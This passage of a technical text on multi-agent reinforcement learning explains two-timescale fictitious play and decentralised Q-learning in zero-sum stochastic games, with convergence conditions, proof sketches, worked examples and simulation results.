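Here v̂(s′) = max_a Σ_b σ̂(b | s′) Q̂(s′, a, b) is the payoff player 1 expects from its best action in s′. Steps 2 and 3 use the beliefs from the start of the stage, and beliefs about other states do not change. The step sizes α and β depend on how often the game has visited s.

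The key condition is that β/α tends to zero, so the Q-values change much more slowly than the beliefs about the opponent. The players then face a nearly fixed stage game in each state, and fictitious play has time to bring them close to its equilibrium. v̂ is then close to the minimax value of the stage game, and step 3 becomes a small step of Shapley's iteration. In Leslie and Collins's actor-critic method for repeated games, by contrast, the strategies changed more slowly than the action values.

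If α is 1/c at the c-th visit, the beliefs are plain frequencies of past actions, and β could be 1/(c log c) from the second visit onwards. The ratio of α to β then grows slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million visits. In a simulation, Sayin and colleagues used roughly c^(−0.51) for α and c^(−1) for β, which gives a ratio of about 870 after the same number of visits. With this α, the beliefs give recent actions more weight than old ones.

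### One update in the example

Suppose that player 1 has the correct Q-values and has seen player 2 show heads, heads and tails in state 1. Its belief in heads is 2/3, and a match is worth 1.375 and a mismatch −0.375, so its expected payoffs are

heads: 2/3 × 1.375 − 1/3 × 0.375 ≈ 0.79

tails: 1/3 × 1.375 − 2/3 × 0.375 ≈ 0.21

Player 1 shows heads. If player 2 shows tails, a step size of α = 1/4 lowers the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 showing heads from 2/3 to 1/2.

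Player 1 also revises its Q-values. It estimates v̂(1) at 0.79, which is what it expects from heads, although the true value is 0.5. Suppose it correctly estimates the value of state 2 at 1.5. The new target for a match is then 1 + 0.5 × (3/4 × 0.79 + 1/4 × 1.5) ≈ 1.484. With β = 0.1, the Q-value of a match rises from 1.375 to 1.386, and that of a mismatch from −0.375 to −0.371. The stage game has therefore barely changed, even though player 1's belief about player 2 has changed a lot.

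### Why the stage games are only approximately zero-sum

Player 2 updates its own estimate in the same way. If player 1's first three actions in state 1 were also split two to one, player 2 expects −0.21 from its better action. The two players' estimates of the value of state 1 then add up to 0.58, although the true values add up to zero, because each player assumes it can exploit the other's past action frequencies.

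This optimism enters the Q-values. Player 2's Q-value for a match goes from −1.375 to −1.364, while player 1's goes to 1.386, so they no longer cancel. The difference is only about 0.02, but it means the players are no longer learning in a zero-sum game. Convergence theorems for zero-sum fictitious play therefore do not apply directly, and Hart and Mas-Colell's result shows that uncoupled rules can fail outside zero-sum games.

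The stage games would stay exactly zero-sum if the players' initial Q-values summed to zero and both players valued each state at the average payoff implied by their past action frequencies. Sayin and colleagues considered this unnatural because each player would have to form beliefs about its own strategy. They instead proved that the deviation from zero-sum disappears over time.

Let g be the largest absolute value of the sum of the two players' Q-values, over all states and actions, and choose a number λ slightly above 1 such that γλ is still below 1. The proof has three parts:

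1. While the Q-values are nearly fixed, fictitious play reduces the sum of the players' value estimates in each state until it is at most about λg. In an exactly zero-sum game g is 0, and this is the usual result that the duality gap vanishes.
2. When one adds the two players' Q-updates, the rewards cancel. The summed Q-values therefore move towards a discounted average of the summed value estimates, which is at most about γλg in size. Since γλ is below 1, g shrinks to zero.
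3. With g near zero, each player's v̂ is close to the minimax value of its stage game. The Q-values then follow Shapley's iteration to the true ones.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and λ = 1.2, the target in part 2 is at most about 60% of the current mismatch.

### The theorem and its visiting condition

The theorem holds for every two-player zero-sum stochastic game in which the players visit each state infinitely often. Both step sizes must tend to zero and have infinite sums, and β/α must tend to zero. With probability 1, the Q-values then converge to the equilibrium Q-functions and the beliefs to equilibrium strategies. Sayin and colleagues state this as convergence to one equilibrium, but when there are several, they prove only that the beliefs approach the set of equilibria.

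The visiting condition matters because a player learns about a state only while the game is in it. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that the condition holds if, whatever the players do, the game has a positive chance of moving from any state to any other within a finite number of stages. The running example satisfies this because every transition has a probability of at least 1/4. It isn't enough for some actions to lead to every state, since players who always choose their best response may stop taking those actions.

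The players do not need to know that the game is zero-sum. The rule is rational as well as convergent, meaning that a player learns a best response to an opponent whose strategy settles. Minimax-Q always optimises for the worst case, so it does not exploit a weak opponent in this way. The result also holds approximately when the rewards are close to zero-sum. If the sum of the two players' rewards never exceeds d in absolute value, the eventual error in the Q-values is at most d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²), which is 12d when the discount factor γ is 0.5. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

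### Learning the game as well

In the model-free version, the players do not know their reward functions or the transition probabilities. Player 1 can no longer calculate a target for every pair of actions, so it uses the reward it has just received and the state that followed. After actions a and b in state s, it updates a single entry:

Q̂(s, a, b) ← Q̂(s, a, b) + β [ r + γ v̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a, b) ]

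Player 1 must see player 2's action b to know which entry to update, as in minimax-Q, and also to update its belief about player 2. It never has to solve a linear program, which minimax-Q requires.

To fill the whole table, each player takes a random action with a small probability ε. This exploration also relaxes the visiting condition, which now requires only that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. But it complicates the two timescales because the step size β now depends on how often a particular pair of actions has occurred, so a rare pair still has large steps when its state already has many visits. Sayin and colleagues therefore require β to be much smaller than α even if the pair has occurred in only a small fixed fraction of those visits. Steps of c^(−ρ) satisfy this if ρ is larger for β than for α and both values are above 1/2 and at most 1.

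With constant exploration, the players approach equilibrium only up to an error proportional to ε. Let R be the sum of the two players' largest absolute rewards. The eventual error in the Q-values is at most εR(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)³, and a player could gain at most 2εR(1 + γ)²/(γ(1 − γ)⁴) by switching to another strategy. In the running example R is 4, so these bounds are 48ε and 576ε. At ε = 0.02 the second bound is 11.5, which is uninformative because no switch in this game can gain more than 6. The bounds are very loose here because the equilibrium and random exploration are both even mixtures, so exploring does not shift the equilibrium.

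The simulated game had three states and four actions per player in each state, with a discount factor of 0.8 and 2% exploration. The value estimates converged to the minimax values in both versions, but more slowly and noisily when the players had to learn the game.

### Best-response dynamics in continuous time

Leslie and colleagues developed a similar idea independently, also with slow values. An earlier model by Perkins had let players calculate the exact future payoff of their current strategies, but he could prove convergence only for sufficiently impatient players, meaning those with a low discount factor. Leslie and colleagues made the players less sophisticated. They treat the value of each state as a running average that both players share:

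dv(s)/dt = [ Σ_a Σ_b π(a | s) σ(b | s) Q(s, a, b) − v(s) ] / t

Q(s, a, b) is the stage payoff calculated from the current values v. In every state, each player's mixed strategy moves at a constant rate towards a best response in the current stage game, while the values change at a rate that falls like 1/t.

Because the players share the values v, the stage games are always exactly zero-sum, which makes the proof shorter. In a fixed stage game, the duality gap shrinks like e^(−t). The changing values can widen the gap, but only by an amount of order 1/t, so it still goes to zero. The values then follow a continuous form of Shapley's iteration, and the strategies converge to the set of equilibria.

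Leslie and colleagues also state that the error in the values shrinks like 1/t, but their equations do not give this rate in every game. In the running example, suppose both players already mix evenly and both values are too high by the same amount e. The stage payoffs are then too high by e/2, so de/dt = −e/(2t), and the error shrinks only like t^(−1/2). With a general discount factor γ, such an error shrinks like t^(−(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9, t must grow about a thousandfold to halve the error.

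In this model the players adjust their strategies in all states at once and see each other's mixed strategies. In a second version, which is closer to actual play, the game moves between states at random times. Each player sees the other's actions and updates its belief only for the current state, although the values of all states keep changing. Convergence is then weaker. At any late enough time, the values and beliefs are very likely to have been close to equilibrium for most of the time so far. This result requires every state to be directly reachable from every other, whatever the players do.

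The same approach works for players who become more patient as they learn. The values are scaled by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, to keep them bounded. If γ rises towards 1 even more slowly than the values change, the scaled values converge to the limit of the game's scaled value as γ approaches 1.

### Games with identical interests

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, turned the shared-value dynamics into a discrete learning rule and extended it to games in which all players receive the same reward. Each player tracks how often every player, including itself, has taken each action in each state, and best-responds in the current stage game. After every stage, it moves the value of each state a small step towards the average stage payoff under those frequencies. The players must know the rewards and transition probabilities.

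They proved that the frequencies converge with probability 1 to the set of stationary equilibria in identical-interest games, provided every state remains reachable whatever the players do. As in the climbing game, the equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. The values do not have to be updated more slowly than the beliefs here, and both step sizes can be of order 1/n, because the players are all trying to raise the same payoff. When one player improves its response, the stage payoff rises. The value estimate then also rises, which raises the stage payoffs in other states. Players can lower the payoff by changing their actions at the same time, but the loss at stage n is of order 1/n², so the total loss is finite.

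This argument fails in zero-sum games, where one player's improvement is the other's loss. If the values change at a constant fraction of the speed of the beliefs, Baudin and Laraki can show only that the error is eventually at most proportional to that fraction. Their rule for zero-sum games therefore halves the fraction after each phase, which restores convergence to equilibrium.

Baudin and Laraki still considered it an open problem whether Sayin and colleagues' rule also converges in identical-interest games. Under that rule, each player values a state by the payoff from its own best action. Two players with the same rewards can therefore arrive at different values, so their stage games may no longer have identical payoffs.

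Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (Baudin and Laraki) considered players who do not know the model exactly. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2022) proved that a smoothed version of fictitious play converges in games where the players may have opposite interests in some states and identical interests in others, as long as only one player controls the transitions out of each state.

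## Decentralised Q-learning in zero-sum stochastic games, 2021

Two-timescale fictitious play requires a player to see the opponent's actions. Individual Q-learning doesn't, but it is designed for a single fixed payoff matrix. In 2021, Sayin and colleagues combined the two into a method for stochastic games in which neither player needs to see the other's actions. Each player keeps a local Q-value q̂(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state, and a value estimate v̂(s) for each state. It updates the Q-values as in individual Q-learning, and the value estimates much more slowly. If both players do this in a zero-sum stochastic game, their value estimates converge to the equilibrium values or close to them, under conditions given below.

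### Two reasons for a Q-value to change

In a repeated game, player 1's average reward from an action undergoes a lasting change only if player 2's strategy changes. In a stochastic game, a local Q-value also includes the discounted value of future play, so it also changes when player 1 revises its value estimates. The table gives player 1's local Q-values in state 1 of the running example for several combinations of player 2's strategy and player 1's value estimates.

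| Player 2's strategy (heads, tails) | Player 1's value estimates (state 1, state 2) | Stage payoffs (match, mismatch) | Local Q-values (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.4, −0.4 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.375, −0.375 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −1, 1 | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.3, −0.3 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.3, −0.3 |

If player 2 keeps to (0.7, 0.3) while player 1's value estimates go from zero to their correct values, the local Q-values rise from (0.4, −0.4) to (0.85, 0.15). The last two rows are harder to tell apart, because a fall from (0.4, −0.4) to (0.3, −0.3) could mean either that player 2 now shows heads less often or that player 1 has changed its own value estimates to −1 and 1. Player 1 knows its own estimates, but without the transition probabilities it cannot work out how much of the fall they caused.

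Player 1 needs only the Q-values to choose an action, so it does not have to explain every change in them. Getting both players to converge is difficult. The convergence proof for individual Q-learning requires the payoff matrix to stay fixed while the players adapt to each other, but in a stochastic game the matrix depends on value estimates that change as the players adapt.

In two-timescale fictitious play, the players keep the stage game nearly fixed by updating the global Q-function slowly. A player who cannot see the opponent's actions cannot maintain this function, because it depends on both players' actions. But the stage payoffs are r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, b) v̂(s′), where only v̂ changes. Player 1 can therefore keep its stage payoffs nearly fixed by updating v̂ slowly, even without knowing what those payoffs are. Any fast change in its Q-values then comes from player 2,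 apart from random noise.

Sayin and colleagues' simulations used steps of c^(−0.9) for the Q-values and 1/c for the value estimates, where c is the number of visits to the state. Between the millionth and two-millionth visits, new data replace about 94% of a Q-value's old content and half of a value estimate's. The stage game is therefore still far from fixed after a million visits. The ratio of the two steps is c^0.1, which is about 4 at a million visits and doubles only when the number of visits grows a thousandfold.

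To explain why real players might behave like this, Ozdaglar and colleagues cite work in evolutionary game theory in which people change their choices faster than their preferences. Here, the stage payoffs act as the slowly changing preferences.

### The algorithm

Player 1 must know a bound R on the absolute value of its rewards. Its expected discounted total then lies between −D and D, where D = R/(1 − γ), and its initial estimates can be any values in that range. In the running example, R is 2 and D is 4.

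Suppose that in state s player 1 took action a, which it had chosen with probability π(a | s), and received reward r. The game now moves to state s′. Player 1 does the following:

1. It observes the new state s′.
2. It updates the Q-value of the action it has just taken:

   q̂(s, a) ← q̂(s, a) + ᾱ [ r + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a) ], where ᾱ is the smaller of 1 and α / π(a | s).

3. It adds one to its count of visits to s′.
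4. It draws its next action from the smoothed best response to its Q-values in s′. With the softmax formula, π(a′ | s′) is proportional to exp(q̂(s′, a′)/τ).
5. It receives its reward and updates the value estimate of s′:

   v̂(s′) ← v̂(s′) + β [ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) q̂(s′, a′) − v̂(s′) ].

All other entries stay the same. The step size α depends on the number of visits to s, while β and the temperature τ depend on the number of visits to s′. Player 2 runs the same five steps on its own rewards. None of the steps uses the other player's actions or payoffs, so the rule is radically uncoupled, and a player can follow it without knowing that there is an opponent.

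Step 2 happens after the game moves to the next state, s′, because it uses the value estimate of that state. It differs from Watkins and Dayan's Q-learning in two ways. First, the player divides the step size by the probability of the action, as in individual Q-learning, so that every entry for the state changes at the same average rate. Second, the player uses the stored estimate v̂(s′) instead of the highest Q-value in s′.

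In step 5 the player moves its value estimate v̂ only a small fraction β of the way towards the expected payoff of its own mixture. This limits the effect of jumps in the Q-values, which sometimes result from dividing by a small probability. If the player instead recomputed v̂(s′) from its latest Q-values each time it needed it, each jump would immediately affect every state from which the game can reach s′. Two-timescale fictitious play uses the expected payoff of the player's best action rather than that of its mixture.

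Capping the step at 1 keeps the estimates bounded. Each new Q-value is then a weighted average of two numbers between −D and D, because r + γ v̂(s′) is at most R + γD = D in absolute value. As in a repeated game, the cap has no effect once α is small enough, but in the running example, with a temperature of 0.1 and α = c^(−0.9), this is guaranteed only after about 10^39 visits. In practice the cap applies only when the player draws an action whose probability is below α, which is rare.

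### One update by hand

Suppose both players start the running example in state 1 with all estimates at zero, a temperature of 1 and a step size α of 0.1. Each is then equally likely to show heads or tails. If both show heads, player 1 receives 1 and player 2 receives −1.

Player 1's step for heads is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Because its value estimates are zero, the target is just the reward, and its Q-value for heads becomes 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, while its Q-value for tails stays at zero. The next time the game is in state 1, player 1 shows heads with probability exp(0.2)/(exp(0.2) + 1), or about 0.55.

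On that next visit, player 1 also revises its value estimate for state 1. Its mixture has an expected payoff of 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.11. With a value step β of 0.01, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.0011, which is about a two-hundredth of the 0.2 change in the Q-value.

Later, the target depends on the next state as well as the reward. Suppose player 1 has the correct value estimates, 0.5 and 1.5, and wins with heads in state 1 again. Its target is 1.25 if the game stays in state 1 and 1.75 if it moves to state 2. After a match, these outcomes have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so the targets average 1.375, the correct stage payoff for a match, without player 1 having to learn the probabilities.

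Player 2's first update mirrors player 1's. Its Q-value for heads falls to −0.2, it shows heads with probability 0.45 on the next visit, and the expected payoff of its mixture is −0.09. The players' estimates of the value of state 1 now move towards 0.11 and −0.09, which do not sum to zero. As in two-timescale fictitious play, the players learn separately, so the game implied by their estimates stops being zero-sum, and the proof has to show that this deviation vanishes over time.

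### Conditions on the step sizes

Both step sizes must shrink to zero and have infinite sums. It is not enough for β/α to tend to zero, because the step sizes in each state depend on that state's own visit count. Suppose state 1 has had a million visits and state 2 only 100,000. With the step sizes used in the simulations, α in state 1 is about 0.000004 and β in state 2 is 0.00001. A visit to state 2 then moves its value estimate by a larger fraction than a visit to state 1 moves the average Q-value there, although value estimates are meant to move more slowly than Q-values. If state 1 keeps getting ten times as many visits as state 2, this continues until state 1 has had 10^10 visits.

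Sayin and colleagues therefore require β to become small relative to α even when one state has had only a fixed fraction of another's visits. The number of visits needed to reach any target ratio of β to α may grow only polynomially as the target shrinks. The steps of c^(−ρ) that work for model-free fictitious play also meet this condition. Steps of 1/c and 1/(c log c) work for two-timescale fictitious play when the players know the game, but they don't meet this condition because log c grows so slowly that the number of visits needed grows exponentially.

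### Conditions on the temperature and the game

The remaining conditions depend on whether the temperature ends above zero or falls all the way to it.

| | Final temperature ε above zero | Temperature falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching every state | Some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other | Every state stays within reach of every other, whatever the players do |
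| Step size α | The squares have a finite sum | The powers α^(2−ρ) have a finite sum for some ρ between 0 and 1 |
| Speed of cooling | Changes in τ are small compared with α | The same, and α^ρ exp(4D/τ) stays bounded |
| Limit of the value estimates | Within a distance proportional to ε of the equilibrium values | The equilibrium values |

At a fixed positive temperature, a player always takes each action with at least some fixed probability, so if some sequence of actions leads to a state, the players will keep following it. This no longer holds when the temperature falls to zero. In a game that moves from state 1 to state 2 only if both players show heads, players at a fixed positive temperature will keep reaching state 2, but players whose temperature falls to zero might in effect stop showing heads and never return there. The running example satisfies both conditions.

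The last condition on cooling is needed because the algorithm divides the step by the probability of the action. That probability can be as low as roughly exp(−2D/τ), so the square of the normalised step can be as large as α² exp(4D/τ). If α^ρ exp(4D/τ) stays bounded, these squares are at most a constant times α^(2−ρ). Their sum is then finite, which is required for the noise to average out.

The price is that the temperature can fall only about as fast as 1/log c. Sayin and colleagues suggest the schedule

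τ = τ̄ / (1 + τ̄ ρ_α ρ log(c) / (4D))

where τ̄ is the starting temperature and ρ_α is the exponent of α. In the running example, with τ̄ = 0.1 and the exponents from the simulations (0.9 for ρ_α and 0.7 for ρ), the temperature would need about 10^110 visits to halve. A higher starting temperature falls faster at first. From τ̄ = 10 it halves after about 13 visits, but it is still about 1.2 after 100 million.

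### The theorem

Suppose that both players follow the algorithm in a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, with the same step sizes and temperatures. If the temperature settles at ε, then with probability 1 each player's value estimates eventually stay within

ε ξ g(γ), where g(γ) = (2 + λ − λγ) / ((1 − λγ)(1 − γ))

of the equilibrium values. Here ξ is the logarithm of the number of joint actions, taken in the state that has the most, and λ is a constant between 1 and 1/γ. The bound is smallest when λ is close to 1, where g is about (3 − γ)/(1 − γ)². It grows quickly with patience: g is 10 at a discount factor of 0.5, 210 at 0.9 and about 20,000 at 0.99. If the temperature falls to zero and the stronger conditions hold, the estimates converge to the equilibrium values exactly.

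The other half of the theorem is about strategies. In each state, take a running average of the mixtures that a player has used there, weighted by the step sizes α. With a final temperature of ε, no player can eventually gain more than ε ξ h(γ) by switching away from the pair of averages, where

h(γ) = [ 4γ g(γ) + 2(1 + λ) / (1 − λγ) ] / (1 − γ).

As the temperature falls to zero, so does the possible gain, so the averages approach equilibrium. A player does not use its average while learning, but can calculate it from its own past mixtures.

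For the running example, with λ close to 1, the bounds are about 14ε for the values and 78ε for the gain from switching. At a temperature of 0.1 they are 1.4 and 7.8. Both are too large to be informative, because the values are 0.5 and 1.5 and no switch in this game can gain more than 6. The true error is zero, because the equilibrium here is even mixing and a softmax player with equal Q-values mixes evenly at any temperature. In games whose equilibrium requires uneven mixtures, such as the repeated game with top, bottom, left and right, smoothing does shift the limit, but the theorem gives only this general bound on the size of the shift.

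### Against an opponent that settles

The rule is rational as well as convergent. If player 2's strategy settles, whatever rule player 2 follows, player 1's value estimates approach the value of a best response to that strategy. With a final temperature of ε, the error is again at most ε ξ g(γ), where ξ is now the logarithm of player 1's number of actions. If the temperature falls to zero, so does the error. The corollary requires player 2's strategy to give every action some probability.

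Suppose that player 2 settles on showing heads 80% of the time in both states. Player 1's best response is always to show heads, which is worth about 1.58 from state 1, compared with an equilibrium value of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, player 1's eventual estimate is within 0.69 of 1.58 by the corollary, so it must end up above the equilibrium value. The actual error would be tiny, because heads is better than tails in state 1 by about 1.04, and at this temperature a softmax player would choose tails only about once in 30,000 visits.

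In principle, this result needs no extra proof. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so player 1 is in effect playing a game in which the opponent has only one action. The logarithm of the number of joint actions is then the logarithm of the number of player 1's actions.

### Why the estimates converge

The proof begins with a single state. Over many visits, the value estimates hardly change, so one can treat player 1's stage payoffs as a fixed matrix Q₁ and player 2's as a fixed matrix Q₂, each with the player's own actions as rows. Write π and σ for the mixtures that the players are using now, and q₁ and q₂ for their Q-values. As α shrinks, the noise averages out and the Q-values follow the equations

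dq₁/dt = Q₁σ − q₁

dq₂/dt = Q₂π − q₂

These are the equations for individual Q-learning, with the stage payoffs in place of the payoff matrix. The temperature changes so slowly relative to α that it can also be treated as fixed. As in a repeated game, player 1's Q-values approach the expected payoffs Q₁σ̂, where σ̂ is the weighted average of player 2's mixed strategies.

If the stage game were exactly zero-sum, the known result for individual Q-learning would finish this part of the proof. But the players' value estimates need not cancel, so Q₁ and Q₂ need not either. Let d be the largest absolute value of the sum of the two players' stage payoffs over all pairs of actions. Sayin and colleagues handle the mismatch with a new Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as the players learn. The central idea is to follow the total that the two players believe they can get, including the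 entropy term that softmax adds:

W = π·q₁ + τH(π) + σ·q₂ + τH(σ)

Each player's mixture already maximises its own part of W, so a small change in π or σ has no first-order effect and only the changes in q₁ and q₂ count. This gives

dW/dt = π·Q₁σ + σ·Q₂π − π·q₁ − σ·q₂

The first two terms are the expected sum of both players' stage payoffs, which is at most d. The last two equal −W plus τ times the two entropies, and the entropies sum to at most ξ. Hence

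dW/dt ≤ d + τξ − W

and W falls until it is at most d + τξ. In words, the players cannot both stay optimistic for long. If each believes that it can beat the other, their actual payoffs will sum to less than they expect, and their Q-values will come down.

W also cannot end up far below zero. Once the Q-values match the other player's average mixture, each player believes it can do at least as well as its own average mixture would, and the payoffs of the two average mixtures sum to at least −d. The expected payoffs the players use to update their value estimates therefore sum to between −d − τξ and d + τξ.

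The proof next bounds e, the largest absolute value of v̂₁(s) + v̂₂(s) over all states. Adding the two players' stage payoffs cancels the rewards and leaves only the discounted sum of their value estimates, so d is at most γe. In step 5 of the algorithm, the players move the sum of their estimates for each state towards a number of size at most γe + τξ. This pulls e down towards τξ/(1 − γ), apart from a little slack that the constant λ provides because the stage games are never completely fixed. With a temperature near zero and a discount factor of 0.5, the limit γe + τξ is about half of e and falls as e falls.

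The two targets in the hand-worked update were 0.11 and −0.09. Their sum, 0.02, is well within the limit τξ, which is 1.39 at a temperature of 1.

Because the stage games are nearly zero-sum, each player's expected payoff in a state must be close to its minimax value in that state's stage game. Player 1 expects at least this value, up to a term of order τ, because no strategy of player 2 can hold it lower. The same holds for player 2. Since the two expected payoffs nearly sum to zero, neither can be far above the player's minimax value. Step 5 is therefore a small, slightly inaccurate step of Shapley's iteration, although neither player solves a stage game or knows its payoffs.

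Because Shapley's iteration is a contraction, the errors in the estimates can shrink even though the players update different states at different times. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the argument, which Tsitsiklis published in 1994 for single-player Q-learning. If every estimate has an error of at most D, then after enough updates in every state, every error is at most slightly more than γD, whatever the order of the updates. Repeating this brings the error to zero if the steps are exact. If the temperature causes a lasting error in each step, the iteration can magnify it by up to 1/(1 − γ). The mismatch between the players contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the bound in the theorem grows like 1/(1 − γ)².

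### Simulations

Sayin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a randomly generated game with five states, three actions per player in each state and a discount factor of 0.6. They ran it 20 times for each of two sets of transition probabilities. The first set met only the weaker condition on reaching every state, and the players' temperature fell to 0.0002. The second set met the stronger condition, and the players used the temperature schedule that falls to zero.

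With the final temperature of 0.0002, the theorem puts the value estimates within 0.0002 × log 9 × 15, or about 0.007, of the equilibrium values. This is small compared with the values in this game, which can be as large as 2.5. Sayin and colleagues report that both players' estimates converged to within that bound. The sums of the two players' estimates went to about zero, as the proof requires, and the spread between runs narrowed over time.

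The players' softmax temperature started at 45,000, where play is almost exactly uniform, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/c. After a million visits to a state it was still 0.045, and after 100 million it would be 0.00065, more than three times its final level. The players therefore in effect explored at random for most of their early learning, which gives accurate Q-values against an opponent who is also playing at random.

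In the vanishing-temperature results, the temperature started at 0.07. On the schedule that Sayin and colleagues used, it falls only to about 0.065 after 100 million visits and would take around 10^98 visits to reach 0.035. The plotted estimates still converged to the equilibrium values, but this cannot be evidence for the limit at zero temperature, because the temperature hardly moved. It is better evidence that the bound for a fixed temperature is pessimistic, since at 0.065 that bound is about 2.1, which would allow almost any outcome.

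The rewards also make the game simpler than its five states suggest. Sayin and colleagues drew each reward at random between −1 and 1, multiplied it by exp(s²) in state s, and rescaled the results. Typical rewards in state 5 are therefore about 8,000 times as large as those in state 4, and the ratio to the other states is larger still. Nearly everything the players can win or lose is in state 5, and the values of the other states depend mostly on how soon play reaches it. The players still had to learn those values by passing estimates from state to state, which individual Q-learning does not do.

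An appendix to the paper covers a larger game, with 20 states and ten actions per player. Over 100 million stages, about five million per state on average, the value estimates again approached the equilibrium values under both temperature schedules. The theorem's bound for the fixed final temperature is about 0.92 here, and all the plotted values lie between roughly −0.4 and 0.6. The experiment is a weak test of the bound because almost any estimates in that range would have satisfied it, but it shows that the algorithm can learn a game of this size, given a very large number of stages.

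### Rates, current play and absorbing states

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, trace this to the Lyapunov function, which shows that the mismatch between the players' payoffs disappears but not how quickly. They and others later proved finite-time bounds for related algorithms.

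Even without noise, the small value steps limit how fast the value estimates converge. Suppose that all of player 1's value estimates are too high by the same amount. Its Q-values are then too high by γ times that amount, which does not affect its choice of actions. With β = 1/c, the error in the value estimates shrinks only like c^(−(1−γ)). A thousand times as many visits reduce it by a factor of 16 at the simulations' discount factor of 0.6, but only by a factor of 2 at 0.9. Larger value steps would correct the error faster, but the players would then also need larger, noisier Q-value steps to keep the two timescales apart.

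Low temperatures cause a separate delay, because a player at a low temperature almost never tries an action that looks bad and can take a very long time to discover that the action has become good. In *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that, for a closely related rule, the guaranteed amount of exploration shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. They identify this as the main obstacle to reaching a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time.

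The theorem's guarantee is for the weighted averages of the players' past mixtures, and it does not show that their current strategies converge. At a low temperature the two can differ a great deal, because the current mixture is very sensitive to errors in the Q-values, as it was in the repeated game with top and bottom. The resulting swings can cancel out in the average while player 1 remains exploitable at any given moment. A player who wants to stop learning and keep a fixed strategy should therefore use the average. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) seeks a polynomial rate for the current strategies, under an assumption about how quickly play reaches every state.

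The theorem does not cover games with absorbing states, which play can enter but never leave. Suppose that state 2 in the running example were absorbing. If both players mixed evenly, the game would spend only two stages in state 1 on average before moving to state 2. The players would keep learning about state 2, but their estimates for state 1 would stop changing after those few stages. Slower value updates or a different temperature would not help, because the players would never return to state 1 to gather more data.

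## How decentralised Q-learning compares with fictitious play

Decentralised Q-learning and two-timescale fictitious play both converge in zero-sum stochastic games, and both rely on slow updates to a player's estimates of the value of future play. They differ in how a player estimates the value of its own actions. A fictitious player combines its beliefs about the opponent with a table of payoffs for joint actions, while a decentralised Q-learner averages the payoffs it has received from each of its own actions.

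| | Fictitious play, game known | Fictitious play, game unknown | Decentralised Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | State, both actions | State, both actions, own reward | State, own action, own reward |
| Stores | States × joint actions (global Q-values), plus beliefs | The same | States × own actions (local Q-values), plus one value per state |
| What converges | Beliefs and Q-values, to equilibrium | The same, up to an error proportional to the exploration rate | Value estimates and average strategies, up to an error proportional to the final temperature |
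| Condition on states | Play keeps returning to every state | Some joint actions lead from any state to any other | The same, but stricter if the temperature falls to zero |
| Condition on step sizes | Q-values change more slowly than beliefs | The same, even for rare pairs of actions | Values change more slowly than Q-values, even across states with unequal visits |
| Against a fixed opponent | Learns a best response | Learns a best response but keeps exploring | Learns the value of a best response, up to an error proportional to the temperature |

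The difference in storage grows with the number of actions the opponent has. In the game with 20 states and ten actions per player that Sayin and colleagues simulated, a fictitious player would keep 2,000 Q-values and 200 beliefs, while a decentralised Q-learner keeps 220 numbers in total. A fictitious player who knows the game also needs its 2,000 rewards and 40,000 transition probabilities.

The players' current strategies may not converge under either rule. In fictitious play, each player ends up with an estimate of the other's equilibrium strategy, while a decentralised Q-learner has to average its past mixed strategies to find its own equilibrium strategy.

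### The price of not seeing actions

The disadvantage of not seeing the opponent's actions is easiest to calculate in one state against a fixed opponent. Suppose that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7 in state 1 of the running example, and that the continuation values are fixed and correct, so a match is worth 1.375 and a mismatch −0.375. Heads is then worth 0.85 to player 1 and tails 0.15. To choose well, player 1 must estimate this gap of 0.7.

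A fictitious player who knows the game learns something about both actions on every visit. If player 2 shows heads, heads would have earned 1.75 more than tails, and if player 2 shows tails, it would have earned 1.75 less. The estimated gap is the average of these numbers, so after n visits its variance is

3.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 2.57/n

A reward-only learner sees the result of one action per visit. Leaving aside the randomness of the next state, each result is 1.375 or −0.375, with a variance of 1.75² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.643. If the learner shows heads with a fixed probability p, it has about np results for heads and n(1 − p) for tails. The variance of its estimated gap is

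0.643/(np) + 0.643/(n(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 this is also 2.57/n, so a player who tries both actions equally often loses nothing by not seeing what player 2 did. This player has half as much data on each action, but the errors in its two averages are independent. The fictitious player's errors always go in opposite directions. If player 2 happens to show heads too often, heads looks too good and tails looks too bad by the same amount. In this game, the effect of having less data on each action exactly offsets the effect of having opposite errors.

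At p = 0.95 the variance is 13.5/n, so the reward-only learner needs about 5.3 times as many visits as the fictitious player to reach the same precision. A softmax player facing a gap of 0.7 has p = 0.95 at a temperature of about 0.24. At a temperature of 0.1 it would play tails only once in about 1,100 visits and need about 275 times as many visits as the fictitious player. Dividing the step size by the action's probability does not remove the need for extra visits, because it gives each try of tails more weight without making the player try tails more often.

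In this example, the disadvantage comes from rarely tried actions. It matters little while player 2's strategy stays the same, because player 1 already shows heads nearly all the time and a more precise estimate of the gap would hardly change its choice.

### Seeing the actions without knowing the game

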